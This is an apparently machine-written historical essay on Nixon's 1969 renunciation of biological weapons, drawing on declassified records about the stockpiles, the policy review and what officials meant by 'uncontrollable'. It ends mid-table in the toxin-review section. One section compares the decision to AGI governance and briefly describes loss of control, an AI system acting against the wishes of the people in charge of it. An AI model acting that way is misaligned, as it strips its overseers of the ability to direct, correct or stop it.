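# Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons and the description of a weapon as uncontrollable

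## What did Nixon give up in November 1969?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced at the White House that the United States would give up biological weapons. These are living organisms, such as bacteria or viruses, that a state uses to cause disease in people, animals or crops, together with the means of delivering them. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare "has massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and that it might produce epidemics across the world. The decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly enlarged its own programme.

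Nixon gave up rather few ready weapons but a good deal of capacity to make more. Two disputed questions depend on what he gave up, namely how far the word "uncontrollable" explains the American decision and why it failed to move Moscow.

### The weapons and the law

Officials began work in May 1969 on a review of chemical and biological weapons policy that Nixon had ordered, known by its file number as the NSSM 59 review. A committee drawn from several departments, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, reported the results on 10 November in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*. The National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his chief advisers on foreign policy and defence, considered the report on 18 November, according to the list of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons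 Convention*. The council therefore had the report's figures a week before Nixon spoke.

The group began by separating two kinds of weapon that officials usually lumped together as CBW. A chemical weapon is a poisonous substance, such as nerve gas, that kills or disables. Most chemical agents act fast, which makes them useful on a battlefield, but an army has to deliver large amounts of them. Biological agents must incubate before anyone falls ill. A small amount can spread infection over a very large area, and the effects are hard to confine to the target. Toxins share features of both, since they are poisons made by living organisms but are not themselves alive and do not reproduce. Nixon's announcement did not settle whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons, and he renounced them separately in February 1970.

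The group also sorted agents by purpose. Lethal agents are meant to kill, while incapacitating agents are meant to make people ill for a time, by the group's definition without lasting injury. The group gave tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam, their own categories. This separation became important when Nixon had to decide exactly what he was renouncing.

International law put few limits on these weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but it does not forbid states to make or keep such weapons. The United States signed it along with 28 other countries, according to DENIX's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*, a US defence department web page. The Senate had still not ratified it in 1969.

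Washington's own policy was hardly firmer. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the country would not use poison gas first but would retaliate in kind. Guidance from 1959 went much further, saying the United States would be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective. The government rescinded that guidance in January 1963 and put nothing comparable in its place. In 1966 the secretary of defence wrote that the president did not expect to authorise lethal agents before an enemy used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found no document that set out national policy comprehensively. So when Nixon renounced biological weapons, he gave up both the right to retaliate with them and, at least on paper, the option to be the first to use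 biological agents that sicken without killing.

### The American programme

The programme began in secret during the Second World War. In April 1942 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Roosevelt in a memorandum that biological warfare was "dirty business" but that the country must be prepared for it. He saw an advantage in putting a civilian agency in charge, because the public would be less likely to suspect the War Department of planning to use the weapon offensively. A 1977 Army history, later released with deletions (U.S. Army 2009), quotes the memorandum. The public first learned of the work from a War Department press release in January 1946.

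After that the programme's existence was no secret, and in the late 1940s the Army justified it to Congress every year. But much of the work stayed hidden. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji describe some two decades of classified trials in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, in which the military released supposedly harmless organisms and materials among Americans without their knowledge. Congress first heard the extent of the testing in public in 1977.

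By the 1960s the Army ran the programme from three main sites. Scientists developed the agents in laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, crews tested them in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas, produced them and filled the munitions (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists where the stocks were held. Pine Bluff held lethal and incapacitating agents for use against people, some in bulk and some already in munitions. Agents for use against crops were at Fort Detrick, Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado and Beale Air Force Base in California. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare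 Programs*, reports that an inventory of July 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax. The stocks also included toxins, among them 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin.

The biological weapons program cost $36.4 million a year. According to the breakdown that the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group gave the NSC, $29.4 million went to research, development and testing, $5.5 million to running the pilot production plant and $1.5 million to replenishing stocks. Research funding had peaked at $39 million in fiscal year 1964, and the Pentagon had since cut it to about $30 million. In August 1969 the Pentagon suspended replenishment of the stocks until the review was over.

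For this money, the country had surprisingly little that it could use at short notice. Aircraft spray tanks were the main means of delivery, and the group counted only eight in the inventory. No missile could deliver a biological agent. The military had approved a warhead for one, the Sergeant, but had never produced it in quantity. There was no large stock of dry agent for use against people, although devices for "special warfare" held small amounts of agent. The public copies of these papers still have gaps (Wampler notes that the government released two versions of the November report with different deletions), so the count may be incomplete, but only large omissions would change the conclusion.

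The chemical arsenal was much larger. The group put it at roughly 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agent, and the proposed chemical budget for fiscal year 1970 at $172 million, nearly five times the biological budget. That ratio overstates the difference somewhat, since $67 million of the chemical money was for tear gas and herbicides. Tonnage is also a poor measure, because biological agents are effective in much smaller amounts. Delivery capacity is a better one, and eight spray devices are very few for a country with worldwide commitments.

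The United States did have people who knew the work and a plant that could produce more agents. Among the arguments for keeping the weapons, the group recorded that without a production facility in readiness, the country would need two to three years to make biological agents in militarily significant quantities. It could not rebuild a lethal capability within the warning time it was likely to get. Renunciation mainly meant losing this readiness, and officials explained that loss plainly to the council.

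### The public statement and the secret order

Nixon spoke in the Roosevelt Room of the White House at about 10:30 a.m., straight after meeting congressional leaders. Franz and colleagues and Wampler both mistakenly place the speech at Fort Detrick, but the photographs and sound recording catalogued in the Nixon Library's *November 25, 1969* come from the Roosevelt Room. Nixon told reporters that no administration had ever reviewed the subject thoroughly at presidential level, and recalled that it had been "taboo" during his eight years on Eisenhower's National Security Council. The White House released a written version the same day, now in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). Both versions contain the same phrase about uncontrollable consequences, so Nixon did not say it by mistake.

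Nixon renounced the use of all biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating, even in retaliation for a biological attack. He confined research to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, and asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which until then only Canada had supported.

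Nixon placed looser limits on chemical weapons. He reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use lethal ones, extended that promise to incapacitating ones, and said he would ask the Senate to consent to ratifying the Geneva Protocol. The promise still allowed the United States to retaliate with chemical weapons, and the country kept its stockpile for that purpose.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, issued the binding instructions in secret the same day. He signed the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, and sent it to the vice president, the secretaries of state and defence, the director of central intelligence and a few others. Its main points match Nixon's public statement. Kissinger told the departments to stop using the term CBW and to speak of two separate programmes. The chemical programme would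 "deter the use of chemical weapons by other nations" and provide a means of retaliation if deterrence failed. The no-first-use promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, so the United States could keep using both in Vietnam. Chemical stocks abroad could stay, except on the Japanese island of Okinawa.

Kissinger limited the programme to defensive research and development, but added that this did not rule out research into those "offensive aspects" of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". The public statement did not include this qualification. Such a clause makes sense because designing a vaccine or an alarm requires some idea of what an attacker might use. Stimson had made much the same argument to Roosevelt in 1942, when it helped start a weapons programme.

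Officials understood the clause to have limits. In the November report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group accepted that even a purely defensive programme needs some offensive research. But it said a defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would work on mass production and on turning agents into weapons. By November 1970 the group reported that all work on the offensive side had stopped. It found only one part of the remaining research that might need to be secret, the characteristics of warning systems, because an enemy who knew them might learn to get round the systems. Still, the distinction between defensive and offensive work depended partly on an experiment's purpose, which is hard to judge from outside a laboratory.

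### Destroying the stocks

The agencies were still planning how to carry out the order in 1970. That year Guhin, an NSC staff member, reported to Kissinger in *Request for Defense's Recommendations re Destruction of Biological Weapons* that they agreed on nearly every stage of the Army's plan for destroying the agents, but disagreed more about the buildings. The Army and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep Fort Detrick running at half capacity. Other Pentagon offices preferred to hand its laboratories to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and move the defensive work elsewhere. Guhin suggested inviting foreign observers to watch the destruction and telling the public that the Pine Bluff plant would not be kept in reserve for a future programme.

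In its November 1970 review, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group said the military would keep its mothballed nerve gas plants in reserve, and would need nine months' notice to restart one and about a year for the others. The group counted about 33,000 tons of chemical agent, excluding what was due for disposal. The Defense Department had declared both the biological factory at Pine Bluff and the laboratories at Fort Detrick unnecessary for a defensive programme. The group expected the destruction to cost $11.5 million, less than a third of what the programme had cost in a single year.

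A year after the announcement, the weapons had still not been destroyed. Plans for destroying them needed an environmental impact statement and White House approval. Between 10 May 1971 and 1 May 1972, according to Franz and colleagues, the Army destroyed the agents meant for use against people, and it finished destroying the anticrop agents by February 1973. The research budget was $11.8 million in fiscal year 1973, down from $31 million in 1969.

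Defensive laboratories kept small quantities of agents for research, as Nixon's decision allowed. In 1975, a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had also kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, which Wampler describes as a violation of the ban. This was a serious breach of a presidential order, but a store that small could not replace the factory, munitions and aircraft equipment that the military had given up.

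### The comparison with AGI

In 1969 Nixon described a weapon that the United States possessed as potentially uncontrollable, and gave it up without waiting for rivals to do the same. His decision is relevant to people who warn governments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They often worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and they worry more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. Anyone hoping for a similar decision about AGI is likely to use a shared-threat framing, which presents a technology as a danger to every state, including the one that builds it. The rival strategic-prize framing presents it as a source of decisive advantage to the state that gets it first. A government can hear both, and evidence that a technology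 is powerful can support either. The comparison with biological weapons is loose in one important respect, since a germ escapes control by spreading, while an AI system would do so by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Soviet leaders could also read Nixon's words, and they went on to build more biological weapons.

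## What did officials mean by calling biological weapons uncontrollable?

Officials and scientists who called biological weapons uncontrollable in 1969 had at least four worries. An agent might drift beyond the target area. The disease might spread from the people first infected to others, or settle in wild animals and return later. The attacker might be unable to predict how many people would fall ill, or how badly. The harm might also reach the attacker's own troops, population or allies.

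Officials who called biological weapons uncontrollable could have meant that the weapons drift, spread by contagion, have unpredictable effects or harm the user's own side. One of these claims can be true of a weapon when another is false. A cloud of anthrax spores can drift a long way without starting an epidemic, because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. A weapon may also stay inside its target area and still make far fewer people ill than its user expected. The evidence for the four claims differs a good deal in quality, so it matters which one an official had in mind.

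### From the staff papers to the speech

The nearest thing to an official definition of "uncontrollable" comes from a ten-page summary that National Security Council staff prepared for a meeting on 30 October 1969. The staff listed four characteristics of biological agents. The agents were highly toxic and fairly cheap, which helped to explain their appeal. Their drawbacks were that they were "relatively uncontrollable", which the staff explained as "effects cannot be confidently confined, even in a large target area", and "relatively unreliable", which meant "effects difficult to predict".

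The staff used "uncontrollable" to refer to drift and a different word for unpredictability. They did not mention epidemics or any danger to American forces in the summary. They considered both drawbacks when judging military utility, meaning what a weapon adds to what a state can already do with its other weapons. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", partly because of these drawbacks, partly because the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and partly because a biological reply to an attack would take too long.

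The State Department has published Kissinger's briefing notes for the meeting as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The notes called the effectiveness and controllability of both lethal and incapacitating weapons "admittedly questionable", and their use for deterrence or retaliation "doubtful at best". The word "admittedly" suggested more agreement than there was, since the Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep a full capability.

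After the meeting, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group revised its report for the council. In the 10 November version, the group described drift a little more mildly, writing that it was "difficult to confine their effects to a given target area". It also added that with some agents the disease could spread beyond the people originally infected.

Nixon went further than either paper. He told reporters that biological warfare "may produce global epidemics and profoundly affect the health of future generations". He turned a possibility that the group had attached to "some agents" into a worldwide danger from biological warfare in general.

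### The scientists' case

The President's Science Advisory Committee had finished its own study in the summer of 1969, and Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger the conclusions on 22 October. According to Wampler's summary of the memorandum, the panel wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy existing stocks and never build new ones. DuBridge agreed. He also wanted the president to publicise any such decision widely, because the lack of a consistent policy had left what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

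The panel wanted no reserve of the weapons, which implies that its scientists did not think them useful for answering a biological attack. This does not show that they expected the weapons to escape control. The reasons a member of DuBridge's office gave in person were mostly about uncertainty.

According to the minutes of the 30 October meeting, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Vincent McRae of the Office of Science and Technology thought the armed services would choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, offered the example of an incapacitating agent used against an island. McRae objected that even there, little data existed for judging how well the weapon would work. Drift is about as small a concern on an island as it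 can be, since the sea surrounds the target, but McRae doubted whether the people there would fall ill in the way that planners expected.

The fullest technical argument came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's. In July 1969 Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty chaired a one-day meeting in Massachusetts of biologists, physicists, lawyers and disarmament specialists. Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, was listed as a participant. In August the president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the meeting, reported on it in a letter to Kissinger (Slater, 1969). The participants judged that the uncertainties in "developing, delivering, detecting and protecting against such agents" probably minimised the need for them. They thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might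 be reasonable for the time being. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States unilaterally ban using, making, stockpiling and even researching biological weapons, while keeping the right to answer a biological attack by any other means.

Slater enclosed Meselson's recent testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so Kissinger had the argument well before the review ended. Meselson presented it to general readers the following May, in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970). He granted that lethal agents could devastate populations over large areas, and that no country had a satisfactory early-warning device or a reliable way of protecting its civilians. But he argued that an army would gain little from them, because their effects were less predictable than those of other weapons, they "might get out of control",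 and better alternatives were already available. A biological arsenal would therefore add to a country's military spending without replacing anything. He wrote that the United States had built a large factory for germ weapons, though nobody had produced a convincing scenario in which it should use them.

Meselson wrote about contagion more carefully than Nixon did. He did not expect states to choose contagious agents, because the disease might spread far beyond the target, perhaps into the attacker's own territory or that of its allies. But he thought epidemics could still start by accident, since military operations would expose people to disease under unnatural conditions. Microbes released in an attack, or even in a test, might also become more persistent or more contagious as they passed through people, rodents or birds. Meselson called this last hazard difficult to evaluate and did not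 estimate its probability.

He was just as wary of agents meant only to make people ill. Planners based their estimates of death rates on natural outbreaks and experiments, but the rate under military conditions might be much higher, and some infants and infirm people would almost inevitably die. When Kissinger asked on 30 October whether an incapacitating agent might kill people who were already weak, Admiral Vannoy had acknowledged that there would be some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick.

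### How long a reply in kind would take

Officials also doubted that the United States could answer a biological attack with biological weapons quickly enough to matter, an objection separate from whether the weapons could be controlled. National Security Council staff pointed to delays in detecting the attack, delivering the counterattack and infecting the target population, but did not say how long each would last. Figures elsewhere in the record can be used to construct a rough example.

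Suppose an enemy attacks American troops overseas with an incapacitating agent like the one Vannoy described, which causes a high fever within two to four days and has effects that last a week or ten days. The United States had no biological detection system in service or in prospect, so sick soldiers would be the first sign of the attack. Assume, generously, that doctors recognise the attack at once, that intelligence officers know who is responsible, and that the president orders a reply in kind the same day.

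The munitions then have to reach the theatre. Officials estimated that bringing chemical munitions from the United States without advance warning would take about 14 days, and biological munitions would have had the same distance to travel. Once the military uses them, the enemy's soldiers go through their own incubation period.

| Stage | Reply in kind | Nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks | Day 0 | Day 0 |
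| American troops fall ill | Days 2–4 | Days 2–4 |
| Reply reaches the enemy | Days 16–18 | Days 2–4 |
| Reply takes effect | Days 18–22 | Days 2–4 |

The Americans would have recovered by the time the enemy fell ill. Even a soldier who developed the fever on day 4 and had it for ten days would recover on day 14.

Before a nuclear reply, the United States would also have to wait for symptoms and would have the same difficulty identifying the attacker. But once the president gave the order, an intercontinental missile would arrive in about half an hour and take effect immediately. Most of the difference in time in this example comes from transporting the biological weapons. If they were already near the front, a biological reply could take effect between day 4 and day 8.

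The investigation might have taken the longest. Council staff thought the United States was unlikely to detect either the attack or the attackers, and Meselson noted that a victim could mistake the onset of anthrax for a common cold. A lethal reply would have taken even longer. Vannoy told the meeting that the country held no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agent, so the factory at Pine Bluff would first have had to make some.

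Kissinger relied heavily on this argument. When he summed up the case against lethal biological weapons for the meeting, he cited the delays and the existence of nuclear and other weapons but did not mention control. Vannoy later replied that nuclear weapons might not always be a substitute, because if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on them, the United States could face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it.

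An enemy might also doubt that Washington would answer an outbreak of fever with something as disproportionate as a nuclear strike. The interdepartmental group recorded a similar worry that a nuclear response to a chemical attack "could prove too escalatory". But a threat to make the enemy's troops ill three weeks later would hardly have been more persuasive. One argument the group noted against keeping biological weapons for lethal attacks on whole populations was that the country did not appear to need them for deterrence.

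### The evidence that commanders could control the weapons

In its November report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed uncertain control as an argument against lethal agents, but qualified this in a footnote on the same page. Biological agents required large safety zones, it wrote, yet their "controllability under other than a strategic attack is possible", judging by tests to date. The group did not say which agency had asked for the footnote. It was most likely the Joint Chiefs, since Vannoy had told the October meeting that they had circulated changes to give the pros and cons a better balance.

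The Joint Chiefs had good reason to care about the point. The report's listed uses for incapacitating agents included preparing an amphibious landing, disrupting operations behind enemy lines and neutralising pockets of enemy troops, each of which depends on keeping the agent away from one's own side. But Council staff thought incapacitating agents gave an advantage only against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

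The footnote deserves some weight because it cites test results, which the statement it qualifies does not. But it does not argue that biological agents could be controlled in a strategic attack, meaning one on cities or a whole population, and council staff thought lethal agents were suited mainly to such attacks. The large safety zones also imply that the agents drift. A commander would control them by leaving a wide margin around the target, which is practical on open ground but much harder in central Europe.

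The footnote drew on extensive tests. According to Meselson's *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001), researchers in the 1950s chose North American cities for secret releases of harmless substitutes because the cities resembled likely Soviet targets. The work culminated in a major series of animal trials in the South Pacific in 1968. Meselson had argued against the weapons throughout the review, but he accepted that the programme had shown the United States could produce weapons capable of killing people, livestock and crops over large areas, though they were subject to "substantial operational uncertainties".

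Trials with a harmless substitute can show where a cloud goes, but because the substitute infects nobody, they cannot show how many people would fall ill or whether they would infect others. Animal trials come closer, though planners still have to extrapolate to people. Researchers also had some human evidence, from Seventh-day Adventist soldiers who volunteered for exposure to Q fever in Utah. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, quoted by Wampler, describes these soldiers as vaccinated, and vaccinated soldiers are a poor guide to the population of a city. McRae could therefore complain of thin data a year after the Pacific trials without disputing their results.

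At the October meeting, Vannoy said that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population, and Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency cited American experiments that suggested the same. McRae's remarks about limited effectiveness were about military use. The interdepartmental group thought that battlefield defences against chemicals, such as masks and filtered shelters, would largely work against biological agents too. American civilians had no such equipment, and there was no plan to provide it. Because the same weapon could devastate a city but do little to a prepared army, officials could call it both unreliable and highly effective without contradicting themselves.

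Chemical weapons could drift too. Shortly before the review, nerve gas escaped during the test of an aircraft spray tank at Dugway and killed thousands of sheep. Meselson wrote in Scientific American that some had been grazing as far as 40 miles away. The interdepartmental group warned that wind, temperature, humidity and terrain affected both chemical and biological agents. Nixon nevertheless kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation. If drift had been enough to rule out a weapon, he would have had reason to give up nerve gas as well. Biological agents differ from chemical ones partly because a small amount can cover much more ground, and partly because living organisms can multiply after the attack.

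### Could the American stocks have caused a global epidemic?

A global epidemic among people normally requires a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so the American stocks were unlikely to cause one. Meselson lists the main agents that the programme developed or stocked as those that cause anthrax, tularemia, brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, together with fungi that attack rice and wheat. Tularemia is not known to pass between people. Brucellosis and Q fever, which people usually catch from livestock, do so only rarely. Mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis, often from infected horses. Meselson wrote in 1970 that anthrax is "not very contagious among humans". Natural cases generally stay local.

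Some of these diseases could still have outlasted an attack. Tularemia circulates in rabbits and rodents, the encephalitis virus can establish itself in animals and mosquitoes, and anthrax spores survive for years in soil. An attack might have left a permanent source of infection in a country that had been free of the disease. That harm would have been serious, and it is the part of the contagion claim that best fits the stocks, but it would have been much smaller than a worldwide epidemic.

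The fungi come closer to Nixon's description, though they attack plants. Wheat rust travels on the wind and can cross borders, so an attack on one country's harvest might have damaged its neighbours' as well. Toxins do not fit the description at all, because they cannot cause spreading epidemics. Meselson pointed this out in a paper he sent Kissinger in January 1970, now in the same archive file as Slater's letter. He still recommended treating toxins like biological weapons, chiefly to discourage other countries from developing them. Fear of epidemics cannot explain why Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970.

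According to Wampler, the United States held one readily contagious human disease, smallpox, in the Central Intelligence Agency's hidden collection, outside the military stocks. Smallpox had caused epidemics on every inhabited continent, but Nixon was probably not thinking of that collection when he spoke.

The officials who prepared the decision do not seem to have checked the fear of epidemics against the list of agents. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked what assurance there was that an outbreak in Western Europe would stay out of the East. According to the National Security Council's minutes, Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared, and did not mention that the agents in stock rarely pass between people. Later, McRae listed not being contagious among the advantages that an effective chemical incapacitant would have over a biological one. Minutes compress what people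 say, so someone may have pointed out that the stocked agents were rarely contagious, but the minutes do not record either man doing so.

Nixon's wording is easier to defend if he meant biological warfare in general. He said that it "may" produce global epidemics, not that American weapons would. Other states could choose other agents, and Meselson included plague and cholera among the diseases that a military might consider. The phrase was a reasonable warning about what biological warfare could become, but it was misleading as a description of the weapons the United States was about to destroy.

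### Which of the claims hold up

The best-supported meaning of "uncontrollable" is "unpredictable". Council staff, McRae and Meselson all relied on the weapons' unpredictability. The field trials were the strongest evidence against it, but they left largely unsettled how the weapons would affect people. More trials with substitutes would not have settled that question; the government would have had to infect large numbers of unprotected people or use the weapons in war.

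The record also supports the claim about drift for large attacks. For smaller ones, the Joint Chiefs probably had the stronger argument, at least where a commander could leave a wide safety zone. The staff phrase "relatively uncontrollable" was about right, and stronger versions went beyond the test results. The claim about contagion has much weaker support. Contagion was a real danger of biological warfare, but it was unlikely with most of the agents in the American inventory, apart from the risk of leaving infection in animals or soil.

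The claim that biological weapons would harm the user's own side is the hardest to judge, because the risk depends on where the target is. Kissinger asked about this risk in Europe, where American troops and allied civilians would have been close to any battlefield. Vannoy's answer, that the population could be prepared, was weak. Two weeks later, the interdepartmental group reported that no effective preventive treatment existed for large-scale attacks or attacks with several agents at once, and that no country was known to have solved the problem. An attack on a distant city with an agent that does not spread between people would have been much less risky for the attacker.

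## Why did Nixon give them up?

Nixon gave up biological weapons mainly because almost none of his advisers thought them worth keeping. His secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, also believed that they endangered the Pentagon's stocks of nerve gas, which it valued far more. Fear that germs would escape control played a smaller part in the decision than in the speech announcing it.

### The scandals of 1968 and 1969

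The issue of biological weapons reached Nixon after a series of embarrassments, nearly all about chemical weapons. After nerve gas killed sheep near Dugway in March 1968, the Army was slow to admit that it had tested anything, and it later paid for the animals without accepting responsibility. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a documentary about the sheep and the Army's practice of sinking old munitions at sea. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, watched it with his wife. She asked what he knew about the matter, and because he knew nothing, he began to investigate. On 8 July nerve agent leaked from a bomb on Okinawa, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story ten days later. The Japanese government had not known that the United States kept chemical weapons on the island.

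The secret releases of microbes among Americans might have caused a scandal over germ weapons too, but the public did not yet know their extent. In 1969 germ weapons were controversial largely because politicians and journalists grouped them with gas under the label CBW.

Congress responded with an amendment to the defence bill, which became law that November. According to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a collection of declassified records with commentary, the amendment required the Pentagon to report to Congress twice a year on both programmes. The Pentagon could no longer spend money on moving lethal agents around the country or testing them in the open air unless it declared the work vital to national security and notified Congress. It also could not buy delivery systems designed specifically for such agents. Laird supported the amendment, although it restricted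 his own department.

### A divided Pentagon

Laird had asked for the review himself. He wrote to Kissinger on 30 April 1969, the day Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Kissinger agreed on 9 May. The document list in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the NSSM 59 order to 28 May.

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird already wanted chemical warfare and biological research treated separately. In the summer of 1969 he told his staff to stop using the term CBW because it lumped the two together, according to the State Department's summary of the meeting. In August, three months before Nixon's announcement, he told reporters that losing an effective chemical deterrent would endanger national security, but that the deterrent value of biological research was less clear because a victim could not always tell who had attacked. He had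 more or less stopped defending biological weapons as weapons, and instead defended the research as a source of vaccines and treatments and as insurance against technical surprise.

The Joint Chiefs still wanted biological weapons. Civilian analysts in the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis sided with the president's scientific advisers and favoured only the research needed for defence. Laird withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper from the review, which probably explains some of the delay that followed. Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who chaired the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, complained to Kissinger that the Pentagon's contribution was late, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October.

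The Pentagon then gave the White House two answers. Laird's office recommended biological research for defence alone. On 17 October, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent Laird their separate recommendations. The Chiefs opposed any promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first and asked for vigorous research to support both attack and defence.

The Joint Chiefs had more at stake in the argument over chemical weapons than in the one over biological weapons. Laird's department had proposed destroying the mustard gas and making no more lethal chemical agent until a safer type of munition was ready. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to answer a large chemical attack on the same scale. According to Kissinger's talking points for the October meeting, as published by the State Department, this would cost $2–3 billion or more, and only the Joint Chiefs favoured it.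 That sum was more than fifty times the annual cost of the entire biological programme.

At the meeting on 30 October, Kissinger asked whether everyone else opposed the Joint Chiefs on biological weapons. Spiers replied that the secretary of state, William Rogers, had not yet considered the issue but his officials would advise him to oppose them. Kissinger also said that the programme's low priority was "a form of tacit arms control", since high-level interest in a weapon sometimes raises its priority.

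### The options paper and the meeting of 18 November

On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a paper with four options for biological weapons. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only incapacitating ones, do only offensive and defensive research, or do only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

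Kissinger summarised the arguments in a few lines. Supporters of the weapons cited deterrence, the time needed to rebuild a stockpile and the possible use of incapacitating agents in an amphibious landing. Opponents pointed to the nuclear deterrent. They also argued that using germs first could lead to escalation and that most nations would consider it illegal. On control, Kissinger wrote only that the "control and effectiveness" of the weapons were uncertain. He did not mention epidemics in this part of the paper, though Nixon also received the interdepartmental group's full report as background.

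Laird telephoned Kissinger that evening to complain that the paper had overlooked public affairs. He said people could support biological research, but biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". When they spoke again shortly before noon the next day, Laird said he did not regard biological warfare as a strategic weapon, and Kissinger agreed that research should continue for defensive purposes. They had therefore settled the main point before the National Security Council met that afternoon.

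Nixon opened the meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant and saying that the government knew little about it. After the director of central intelligence briefed the council, Wheeler presented the military case. He began with chemical weapons and gave them most of his time. Biological weapons were mainly a deterrent, he said, and the country's stocks came to pounds rather than tons. Agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but would take years to reopen once closed. Wheeler thought it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to a biological attack. Since the country could not verify what its enemies had, he wanted to keep both the stocks and the option of making more.

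Nobody supported Wheeler. DuBridge said that the value of biological retaliation was unclear, since the disease might take two weeks to appear and the retaliation another two. He added that scientists did not know how it would spread and were unsure about possible epidemics. Wheeler gave way a little later. He said the Joint Chiefs "don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and would like a minimal defensive research programme. This was very close to what Kissinger had recommended.

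The minutes do not record why Wheeler changed his position. He may have seen that he was going to lose. He also probably did not want to spend his influence on a small programme when Laird was proposing to cut the chemical stocks.

Laird then explained the political problem more openly than anyone else. He said that treating chemical and biological weapons together was "a bad trap", because people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence. He thought biological weapons had no deterrent value. Nixon agreed that the two had become mixed up and should be separated. He called the public relations aspect "very important" and asked for a positive statement, released on a Sunday for Monday's newspapers, that would show the right leadership while keeping national security in mind.

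According to the minutes, Nixon gave no reason of his own for giving up germ weapons and said nothing about epidemics. The minutes are condensed, and Nixon may have had reasons he did not tell his advisers. But those present mostly talked about deterrence, tear gas, Congress and the press.

### The toxin review

Within weeks of Nixon's announcement, the New York Times reported that officials disagreed about whether it covered toxins. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study, known as NSSM 85, due on 16 January. The interdepartmental group counted less than 15 pounds of lethal toxin in bulk and 100 pounds of incapacitating toxin, held for research, and described these stocks as "only a token military capability". The military also had some obsolete poison bullets, which it was due to destroy.

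Two months after Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones, his advisers were still working out which weapons belonged in each category. Kissinger began the review meeting on 29 January by asking what a toxin was. McRae thought officials should treat toxins as chemicals because toxins do not reproduce. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, is astonished that the people in the room had such trouble distinguishing a toxin from a disease.

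They soon turned to what other people would think. McRae warned that by making toxins from living organisms, the United States would be indirectly returning to biological production. Frank Shakespeare, who ran the United States Information Agency, the government's publicity service abroad, thought this would weaken the effect of Nixon's statement. Richard Pedersen of the State Department observed that although toxins were chemical, they were "biological in the public mind". Kissinger, by contrast, worried that if the president renounced toxins completely, critics might reopen the question of chemical weapons.

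The final paper offered Nixon three options:

| Option | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Keep the right to make toxins by any method | The Joint Chiefs |
| Give up toxins made from living organisms, but keep the right to make them by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and David Packard, Laird's deputy |
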